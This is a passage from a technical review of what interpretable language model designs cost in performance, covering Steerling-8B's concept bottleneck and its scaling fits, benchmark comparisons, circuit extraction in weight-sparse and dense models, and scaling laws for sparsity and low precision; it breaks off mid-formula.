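Those shared budgets would be enough to measure the loss gap directly, but the paper only plots the losses as points and gives no figures for the gap at equal compute, even in the appendices. The fitted exponents are therefore the main numerical evidence of how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

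### Why the offset is not fixed

Guide Labs' early post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* called interpretability a "fixed tax". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's web summary of the paper, says that the constrained models follow their baselines "with the same slope and a small constant gap". The paper's exponents contradict this, since the slopes differ and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

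Madsen and colleagues write that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed offset for each type of model. But each type has only one fitted exponent, so the shift must be a single number. Calling it fixed therefore doesn't show whether the loss gap stays the same.

A constant loss gap would make the constrained model's curve slightly shallower, because a given improvement in nats is a smaller fraction of a larger loss. For example, if the dense model has a loss of 3 nats and an exponent of −0.060, a constant gap of 0.1 nats would give the constrained model an exponent of about −0.058. A constant compute multiplier would leave the exponent unchanged. The constrained model's measured exponent is −0.070.

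Taken literally, the exponents mean that the constrained models eventually overtake the dense ones. The table shows what would happen if the constrained model's loss started 5 per cent higher, which is an invented figure.

| Increase in compute | Constrained autoregressive model's loss | Constrained diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% higher | 5% higher |
| 10 times | 2.6% higher | 0.5% higher |
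| 100 times | 0.3% higher | 3.8% lower |
| 1,000 times | 2.0% lower | 7.9% lower |

This is very unlikely to continue. A dense transformer with the same layers can produce any prediction the constrained model can, because the finished module passes on h unchanged. The concept labels might help a model learn faster, since they contain information from the language models that helped write them, but they can't lower the best loss the architecture could reach. For the same reason, both models in a pair should have the same irreducible loss, yet the fitted value falls by about 0.7 nats in each pair when the module is added. The confidence intervals overlap, so this drop may be an error in the fit.

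Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to the concept library, which has the same number of entries at every model size, so it makes up most of a small model and very little of a large one. The last column below shows the arithmetic per token for each model with and without the module, calculated with their formula.

| Parameters without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Arithmetic per token, relative to no module |
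|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 2.9 times |
| 87 million | 55% | 1.5 times |
| 401 million | 26% | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 1.1 times |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 1.04 times |

This explanation is convincing because the smallest constrained models use about two thirds of their arithmetic on the module, leaving much less for the transformer layers or training tokens at equal compute. Larger models avoid most of this disadvantage, so the loss falls faster as compute grows. In Steerling-8B, the module makes up about 4 per cent of the parameters and adds a similar share of arithmetic.

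If this is right, the gap should stop shrinking once the library is a negligible part of the model. It might settle near zero or at a level that matters. The study doesn't show which, because the library's overhead and the effect of the constraint are mixed together in every small model. Comparing pairs of models with the same transformer layers and the same number of training tokens would separate the two effects, as would using a library that grows in proportion to the model.

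### Forecast loss at 8 billion parameters

Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with a larger share of mathematics and code. In total, training used about 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest budget in the scaling study. The validation loss was 2.72 nats, while the fit that includes an irreducible loss had predicted 2.61. The plain power law, with an exponent of −0.072, would have predicted about 2.25, so loss did not keep falling as steeply as it had among small models.

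Madsen and colleagues see the 0.11-nat error as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models with scaling laws. The forecast is reasonable over such a long range, but it comes from smaller models that also had the module, so it doesn't show how well a dense model would have done. An error of 0.11 nats also corresponds to a 12 per cent difference in perplexity, so a substantial loss of performance could fall within it.

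The fitted curve for dense diffusion models can't fill the gap either. Its irreducible loss is 2.658 nats, which would mean that no dense diffusion model of any size could beat Steerling-8B by more than 0.06 nats. That is hard to believe. The figure also depends on how one estimates a diffusion model's loss. Four methods applied to the same dense models gave irreducible losses from 1.9 to 3.4 nats.

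Madsen and colleagues report no comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, trained on the same data with the same recipe. They also report no autoregressive version at this size. They chose diffusion partly for interpretability, so any performance lost by using it is arguably part of the performance lost to interpretability.

### Benchmarks against other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks and gives each model's compute relative to Steerling-8B's. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

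| Model | Relative compute | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% | 54.6% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% | 61.9% |

The six other models average 57.8 per cent, so Steerling-8B's average is about 11 per cent lower in relative terms. This agrees with the paper's statement that Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10 per cent of models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, the six-model average combines two models that score slightly lower than Steerling-8B with four that score 8 to 16 points higher.

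Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K, where it scores 44.4 per cent, LLaMA2 13.1 and DeepSeek 17.4. Without that test, both are ahead of it. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score was 14.0 per cent before the final 150 billion training tokens, which included a large set of mathematics problems. The lead therefore probably reflects the training data more than the architecture.

LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much compute. It scores 10 points higher on average. The two models score almost the same on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B scores higher on the harder ARC science questions, but LLaDA leads by about 20 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by more on mathematics.

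The bottleneck may account for little of this difference. Madsen and colleagues found that their training data contained too little mathematics and code, and that they masked too much of the text late in the run. The model's MMLU score had fallen about a quarter from its peak, to 29.8 per cent, by the end of the first 1.2 trillion tokens. It recovered to 46.4 per cent after they changed the masking and the data. These faults could easily explain several points of the gap, but measuring their effect would require a dense model trained the same way.

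Steerling-8B compares less well with other models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. It averages 33.6 per cent on six tests, below LLaDA (54.7) and LLaMA3 (55.4) but still above LLaMA2. Four of the six tests were also among the earlier seven, but the other models were tuned on different data, so the cause is again unclear.

### Whether the concepts explain the predictions

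Madsen and colleagues also measured how interpretability changes with scale. All four measures improved with compute in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models. The table compares Steerling-8B before instruction tuning with forecasts from the small models.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
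| Share of logit magnitude from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their names, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The low detection error is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. In a held-out test, the model that labels the data assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also have an error of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, provides better evidence. It reports a score of 96.2 per cent for how well the model ranks passages that contain a concept above passages that don't, where chance is 50 per cent.

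The share of logit magnitude matters most because it measures how much of the prediction passes through concepts. For each prediction, the researchers take the absolute values of the logit's three parts, two from concepts and one from the residual, and divide the sum of the concept parts by the total. On average, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total and the residual for 12.4%.

This share can make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts contribute 4 to a logit, the unknown concepts −3.5 and the residual 0.5. In absolute value, the concepts account for 7.5 out of 8, or 94 per cent, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 1. The 0.876 figure also counts unknown concepts, which have no names until someone interprets them after training, so it is not the share from named concepts alone.

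The residual may not keep shrinking as models grow. A fit based on compute alone allows the concepts' share of the logit magnitude to approach 1, but it explains only 50 per cent of the variation in the diffusion data. A fit that uses model size and training tokens separately explains 88 per cent, and its predicted share levels off at 0.864 (interval 0.852 to 0.882). Steerling-8B's share falls inside that interval. If the second fit is right, about an eighth of the logit magnitude will keep passing through the residual however large the model becomes.

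The researchers can also make the model write about a concept by adding the concept's vector to its hidden states. They scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality, then combined the two scores. After the main training run, this method scored 1.020, compared with 1.156 for putting the concept in the prompt. It had no effect for about a third of the concepts. The final stage also trained the model to respond to these vectors, and the score rose to 1.148. In a separate test, adding this training hardly changed the benchmark results.

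### How information bypasses the concepts

Madsen and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters without the residual channel, so all of its predictions had to pass through the known and unknown concepts. Its loss ended well above that of the same model with the residual, and its HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the model lost nearly half its margin over chance. They kept the residual for this reason, and because they didn't know how the loss would grow at larger scale.

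This result gives a better idea than Steerling-8B's results of how much a strict concept bottleneck would reduce performance. But some of the reduction may come from training. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* points out that the residual lets gradients flow from the output straight back to the input. In Madsen and colleagues' models, the unknown concepts partly block that flow, so removing the residual may also have weakened the training signal for the layers below.

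By contrast, Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model only slightly changed its scores on several benchmarks, though the post shows this only as a chart. The two results are compatible. Training with a residual lets the network learn normally while the unknown concepts learn to reproduce whatever the known concepts miss. By the end of training, the unknown concepts may do this well enough to replace most of the residual.

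In that case, the unknown concepts are themselves a kind of bypass. Nothing requires them to have a meaning that a person would recognise. To save memory, the designers built the unknown concepts' 101,196 vectors from 256 shared directions. The vectors must therefore overlap heavily, so their effects on the output layer can't be independent. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless say that the module avoids superposition by construction, because each concept has its own vector. Each concept does have its own strength, which researchers can read off directly.

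Information can also leak through the known concepts. A strength of 0.73 for "sport" might encode something besides how much the text is about sport. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several concept bottleneck models that classify images, measuring how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a looser version that gives each concept a whole vector scored 0.098. Another design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A useful test of Steerling-8B would therefore measure both leakage and reliance on the residual. Madsen and colleagues' four measures cover the residual, but not this kind of leakage.

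The module's largest omission is that it doesn't explain the 32 transformer layers below it, which remain dense and contain about 96 per cent of the parameters. For a question such as 7 × 8, the module might show that an arithmetic concept raised the logit for "56", but not how the network worked out the product. Most of the known concepts describe what a passage is about, not steps in a computation. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. They aim to attribute outputs to concepts, which is a much narrower goal than finding the circuits that weight-sparse models are meant to expose.

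Comparing Steerling-8B's small overhead with the 100-fold to 1,000-fold overhead of weight-sparse transformers is therefore misleading. A closer comparison would be a sparse autoencoder fitted to the last hidden state of an ordinary model, with its reconstruction error added back as a residual. This would also split every logit exactly, and it wouldn't change the model's loss. Steerling-8B's advantages over this setup are that its known concepts had names before training began and that training encouraged the model to use them. Madsen and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so how much these advantages matter is an open question.

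### The cost of labelling the data

The module also needs training text with concept labels. To build the library, Madsen and colleagues had a 24-billion-parameter language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, and had the language model name the rest. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to assign the concepts and ran it over about 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

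The paper's figure for training compute excludes labelling, which can be roughly estimated. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so labelling the full corpus took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2 per cent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. If the original tagging needed 500 tokens per passage, it added a little over 1 per cent. Labelling therefore takes about as much compute as the module itself, and later models can reuse the labels.

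Labelling takes up a much larger share of training compute for small models, because the compute it takes per token doesn't depend on the size of the model that uses the labels. It would add nearly 30 per cent to the training compute of the 401-million-parameter model. For the smallest model, if nothing else shared the labels, it would almost quadruple the total, from about 0.4 billion to 1.6 billion operations per training token.

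The quality of the labels also limits what the concepts can mean. Another language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. The concept names seem good. Eight people rated names for 34 of the concepts against lists of typical words, without knowing who had written the names. They gave the library's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But 34 concepts are only 0.1 per cent of the library, and a good name doesn't guarantee that the labelling model applies it to the right passages.

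## Whether the bottleneck changes the algorithm a model learns

Few developers will deploy a model that needs hundreds of times more compute, so constrained models with that much overhead are useful mainly for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers learn the same recurring circuits whether they are sparse or dense, small or large. If so, researchers who find a mechanism in a sparse model would know what to look for in a dense one. This only works if the constraint leaves the algorithm the model learns more or less unchanged.

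The evidence so far suggests that weight-sparse and dense models are worse at predicting the same tokens, and that bottlenecks change how a network stores its computation. It is much less certain whether models with and without bottlenecks use the same intermediate steps, partly because the methods for extracting those steps are unreliable.

### Three meanings of "the same algorithm"

Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another gets the same answer by computing n(n + 1)/2. A third program follows the same steps as the first but packs its two variables into a single large number to save memory. A constrained model can likewise differ from a dense one in the steps it follows or in how it stores its variables, and each difference needs its own kind of evidence.

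| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the constrained model make the same predictions? | Agreement on individual tokens, including the ones both models get wrong |
| Does it perform the same steps? | The same intermediate results in both models, with the same effect on the output when a researcher changes them |
| Does it store the steps in the same form? | How many units carry each intermediate result, and how many results each unit carries |

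### Predictions, token by token

Two models with the same average loss may still do well on different tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found a strong correlation. A strong correlation alone is little evidence of similarity, because any two competent models predict common phrases well and unusual names poorly. But this correlation was about as strong as the one between dense models that differed only in their random seeds. By this measure, making the weights sparse changes a model's predictions about as much as changing the seed does.

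Gao and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so two models that both give it 60 per cent have the same loss even if they divide the other 40 per cent differently. The evidence also comes only from models trained on Python code, much of it deliberately simple.

The result doesn't extend to every bottleneck. One of the top-k language models had almost the same perplexity as a narrower dense model but scored 24 points lower on school science questions, so the two weren't making the same predictions. For weight-sparse models, the answer to the first question is probably yes, at least on ordinary code. For other designs, the answer depends on the constraint, and few papers report per-token losses.

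### The bracket-counting circuit

The best evidence about steps comes from a circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It does this in three steps:

1. **Detect brackets.** The embedding of an opening bracket sends a signal into three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up into a single "open bracket" value.
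2. **Average over the context.** The same head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the average of that value. It writes the average to one residual channel, where a larger number stands for deeper nesting.
3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 has an attention sink, a fixed alternative that absorbs its attention when the average is low. When the average is high enough, the head switches on and raises the probability of a double bracket.

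A real counter would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. This circuit averages instead, which suggests two ways to make it give wrong answers. To use invented numbers, suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Input | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 10 tokens | 1/10 = 0.10 | Single | Single |
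| Nested list, 10 tokens | 2/10 = 0.20 | Double | Double |
| Nested list, 40 tokens | 2/40 = 0.05 | Single | Double |
| Flat list after a two-token comment with an unmatched bracket | 2/12 = 0.17 | Double | Single |

Gao and colleagues tried two attacks on the model, and both worked. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a long nested list made it close the list with only one. The long-list attack worked on the complete model as well as the extracted circuit, and the errors closely followed the strength of the signal in the nesting-depth channel.

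The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method than shared successes, because models using different methods can reach the same right answer but are less likely to make the same odd error. Researchers had also predicted the error from the sparse model's circuit before anyone looked for it in dense models.

Even so, the dense models might fail on long lists for another reason: long lists may be rare in the training data, or the models may be worse at using distant tokens. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the comment attack fools dense models too, or whether dense models contain a similar average. Finding that average in a dense model and changing its value would be a much more direct test.

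The three steps are also a simplified account of the sparse model. The researchers removed components they judged redundant and rescaled others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition if applied generally. For example, an attention layer between the two main ones does much the same job as the first. Replacing its output to the nesting-depth channel with a simple linear function of the first layer's output raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats, while removing that output raised it by 0.004. This supports their view that the layer is mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

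The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say this circuit would probably be hard to trace without examples of the task. They were more confident about a simpler circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and a later attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. They chose both tasks partly because the circuits looked simple, so these circuits may not be typical of what the model does.

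### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues used bridges to try to make a sparse model's steps correspond to those of a particular dense model. They placed a bridge before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse.

Besides reducing the usual prediction loss, training aims to make the bridges translate accurately and hybrid models make the same predictions as the dense one. A hybrid might run the first three layers of the dense model, translate the activations, and finish with the sparse model, or the other way round. Testing every mixture of sparse and dense layers would be ideal, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so the researchers used only hybrids that switch once.

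They then used the bridges to carry a change from the sparse model to the dense one. In a sparse circuit, they picked a channel that seemed to represent something understandable. They measured how its activation differed between two prompts, translated the difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations at increasing strength.

In the first experiment, the channel recorded whether a single or double quote had opened a string. The prompt used a double quote, and the researchers pushed the channel toward its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

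In the second experiment, the models had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". The sparse model had a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Pushing this channel toward its "while" value on a "return True" prompt made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues say this is consistent with having changed only part of the dense model's representation of the line.

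These experiments show that a sparse model's channel can correspond to something the dense model uses. They don't show that the two models would learn the same steps if trained separately, because training pushed the sparse model to match the dense one. The researchers also chose both channels by hand, near the end of four-layer models, where an edit can change the output even if the models' earlier steps differ.

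### When pruned circuits misdescribe the model

Claims about the steps a model takes depend on the extracted circuit being the one the model uses. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found several signs that the extracted circuit isn't always the one the model uses.

The pruning software may find the nodes the model relies on, or it may find a set that does the task only because the other nodes are switched off. Suppose one node raises the score for a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. In the full model they cancel out, but if the software keeps only the first, the circuit will strongly favour the word even though the full model does not.

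The clearest sign that pruning can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do came from a nonsense task. In the normal task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the targets to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, neither of which is a sensible continuation. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted these targets with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The normal task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for a task the model doesn't perform.

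Pruned circuits for sensible tasks could also work differently from the original model. In the original model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded only to names, but the explanation left out the step in which the model finds the name.

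Individual nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements, but only in the circuit. In both cases, a label based on the circuit would misdescribe the original model.

The most serious failure involved new inputs. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the final pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they matched, so it can't have been using that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many of which were almost always wrong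 when the genders matched.

Normalisation may account for part of the problem. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm magnifies what remains, much as it magnified the small activations in softmax linear unit models. When Drori fixed the LayerNorm scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They handled matching genders better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scale isn't a complete solution.

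These results don't transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks in hindsight that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have taken about 100 nodes. Drori also says that the findings show a flaw in the pruning method and are weak evidence on whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

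Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that requires a circuit to still work when researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on a random other input. They found this much harder to satisfy than replacement with averages. They argued that averages were acceptable because putting a model in an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. The nonsense task weakens that argument because a search over many combinations of nodes can find helpful distortions even if they are rare.

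However, the bracket circuit correctly predicted how the full model would behave on inputs unlike those used to find it, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. This is good evidence for this one circuit, and better evidence than small size or low loss.

Comments on Drori's post were broadly supportive. One commenter found the evidence of nodes changing roles convincing but was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, having generally seen the opposite. Another had seen similar false circuits with a different method and suggested having an adversary switch off whichever nodes outside the circuit do the most damage, rather than switching off all of them. A circuit that depends on a convenient set of deletions should then fail. The commenter added that the adversary needs limits, or it will break genuine circuits by exploiting noise.

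### Comparing circuits between models

Even with a faithful extraction method, researchers would still have to decide whether two circuits are the same. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, by Sheng and Fu, shows how much the answer can depend on small choices. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The models had 0, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of their weights set to zero, with three random seeds at each level. Sheng and Fu mainly compared the dense models with those that had 75 per cent zeros.

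Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each circuit and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The dense and sparse models had an overlap of 0.028 when ties in importance were broken at random. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads, when the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. Many heads were tied, so this put the same ones on both lists, and the higher score is not strong evidence of a shared circuit.

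That low figure doesn't show that the algorithms differ, either. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Separately trained models could therefore carry out the same steps in different heads.

A second measure avoids this problem because it groups connections by their layer, the types of component they join, and whether simpler proofs use the same components. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selections. But this measure is a weak test of whether two circuits are the same. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same sparse model, the two versions scored 0.78 to 0.80, against a random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77.

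In one closely examined example, the dense and sparse models used different components to carry out similar steps. In both, an attention head selected part of the input and wrote it to the residual stream, and later MLPs raised the scores for the correct proof commands. This is consistent with both models having learned the same algorithm, but the description is general enough to fit many algorithms.

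Some of their conclusions were more stable. Circuits for compound proofs contained components that the circuits for their simpler parts lacked. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on compound proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed above 99 per cent. So the circuits identified components that matter for compound proofs, even though comparing circuits couldn't show whether two models work alike. Sheng and Fu recommend that every such study report its extraction rule, its tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

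The second question therefore has no general answer yet. Sparse and dense models plausibly use the same steps to count brackets, and the bridges show that a sparse model can learn to share some representations with a dense one. Neither result shows how often separately trained models learn the same algorithm.

### One function in two forms

The question of form is easier to answer, because researchers can hold the function roughly fixed and change only the network that computes it. Korznikov and colleagues did this by training a dense MLP to give the same outputs as the middle layer of their Sparse Transformer for the same inputs. The dense MLP had 1,024 neurons instead of 8,192, and its normalised squared error was 0.078.

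To find which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, they measured the dense neurons' average activity whenever that sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total. Conversely, a typical dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. These figures are consistent, since there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one and 8 × 20 is 160.

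One dense neuron combined four unrelated kinds of prediction: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", either "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". A dense neuron's weights generally resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled neurons. Sparse neurons that were often active together also tended to end up in the same dense neurons.

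This is good evidence that a readable layer and an unreadable one can compute nearly the same function. It doesn't show that an ordinary model trained on text contains a hidden version of the Sparse Transformer, because the dense layer learned only by copying the sparse one. The 0.078 error also allows small differences that could matter for rare inputs.

Dense models trained on text show related effects. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability team, rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, features and outputs. One of the strongest connections runs from the token "IN" to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Such connections can arise because all information has to pass through a narrow residual stream, and they are not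 part of a useful algorithm. Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the helpful connections still seemed to outnumber the original model's parameters, so removing the interference would not leave a small, readable program.

Routing also changes a network's form. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) describes a mixture in which each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one coordinate of the layer's output. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues first tested this design on an artificial task in which each input had one of 32 hidden causes. The model predicted as well as before, and its coordinates separated the causes more clearly than those of dense models or ordinary mixtures.

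They then trained language models on 10 billion tokens and scored how well a written description of each coordinate fit new text, compared with descriptions of other coordinates.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Coordinate score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary mixture | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The new design is slightly better than the dense model on both measures. It is more readable than the ordinary mixture, but its loss is about 0.2 nats higher. The ordinary mixture has a third more total parameters and does about 3 per cent more arithmetic per token, which may explain part of the gap.

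Mixtures and dense models may still represent many of the same things. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) fitted a single list of features to the activations of a small mixture and a small dense model with equal active parameters. They classed 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture. Many of the shared features pointed in different or opposite directions in the two models. This may mean that the method overestimates how much the models share, although separately trained models could easily represent the same feature in different directions. The study did not check what the features meant.

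Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found evidence of a changed form in weight-sparse models by removing one weight at a time from the complete model, so Drori's objections to pruned circuits don't apply. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strict test, while the dense models had hardly any weights with that much influence. On the third question, then, bottlenecks do change the form of the algorithm, and often make it easier to read.

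### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Changing the form of the algorithm is worth the loss in performance only if ordinary models can't provide something similar. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a standard dense model with no special training. In one set of tasks, the model must make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it.

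Earlier studies had concluded that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices of method. The earlier studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, and switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons but not with output coordinates. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance removed the rest of the difference, so neurons did as well as autoencoder features.

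The researchers also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

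This weakens the case for making training much less efficient, but the circuits are not equivalent to those in weight-sparse models. The 200 neurons describe only the MLPs, since the test left the attention layers intact. Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to recover just over 80 per cent of the model's behaviour on the verb task, whereas the sparse model's string-closing circuit has nine. The models and tasks are so different that the ratio means little, but nobody could read 100,000 edges by hand. Arora and colleagues say that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

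Their circuits may be less vulnerable to the problems Drori found, because their method ranks neurons by estimated importance instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss. Drori expects such methods to be more faithful but hasn't tested them, though the commenter who proposed the adversary suspects that recent work on neurons has the same flaw. A fair comparison would apply one extraction method, with an adversarial check, to sparse and dense models of equal loss.

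Until someone runs that experiment, the choice between an ordinary model and a weight-sparse one depends on what a researcher needs. Researchers can already find the neurons behind a particular behaviour in an ordinary model and change what those neurons do. Following a computation from one connection to the next is still much easier in a weight-sparse model, and this is the main benefit of its extra training compute.

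## How the cost changes with model size and training data

Whether a readable model of useful size is practical depends on how the performance loss changes as models grow. Most interpretability projects trained models of only a few sizes, but researchers who use sparse weights or low-precision numbers to save computation have trained hundreds of models and fitted formulas to the results. In nearly all of these formulas, the loss gap shrinks as models grow. The formulas differ on the effect of more training data, and some recent ones include a part of the gap that never goes away. The constraints they cover are much milder than those readable models need.

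### Weight sparsity as a change in model size

The usual scaling law for a dense model is L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, worked out where weight sparsity enters this formula. They trained 48 text models and 112 image models with 0, 50, 75 or 87.5 per cent of the weights at zero. For the text models, the fit was

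L = (16.8 (1 − S)^0.722 + 45.0) · N^(−0.245) + data term + E

where S is the share of zeros and N counts only the nonzero weights. Sparsity appears only in the bracket, so it works like a change in model size.

At S = 0.75, the bracket falls 17 per cent, from 61.8 to 51.2. A dense model would need 2.16 times as many weights to get the same reduction, so a sparse model with 100 million nonzero weights matches a dense one with 216 million. The sparse model has 400 million weights in total, including zeros, so the matching dense model is only 54 per cent of its size. On hardware that multiplies the zeros, the sparse model's compute multiplier is therefore about 1.85 at equal tokens.

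According to this law, the multiplier is the same for every model size and amount of data. The gap to a dense model with the same total number of weights shrinks by about 43 per cent for each tenfold increase in size, and more training tokens don't change it. The law also gave a good prediction for a model with almost seven times as many nonzero weights as any in the fit.

Two 2025 papers simplified the law. *Compression Scaling Laws*, by Frantar, Evci and colleagues, multiplies the total parameter count by a single number for each type of compression. A model with 75 per cent of its weights at zero matched a dense model with 62 per cent as many parameters. The earlier estimate was 54 per cent, and the researchers attributed the increase to better training settings. Jin and colleagues kept the scaling law for dense models but set N, the parameter count, to its average over training. For the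 2023 pruning schedule at 75 per cent sparsity, that average is 53 per cent of the full count, close to the earlier estimate of 54. At 87.5 per cent sparsity, the average is 45 per cent, while the earlier estimate is 33.

### Low precision and the effect of more data

Quantized training rounds weights, activations or both to a few allowed values. A 4-bit number, for example, can take only 16 values. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models at various precisions and also described the effect as a smaller model:

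N_eff = N · f(weights) · f(activations) · f(attention), with f = 1 − e^(n − P/γ)

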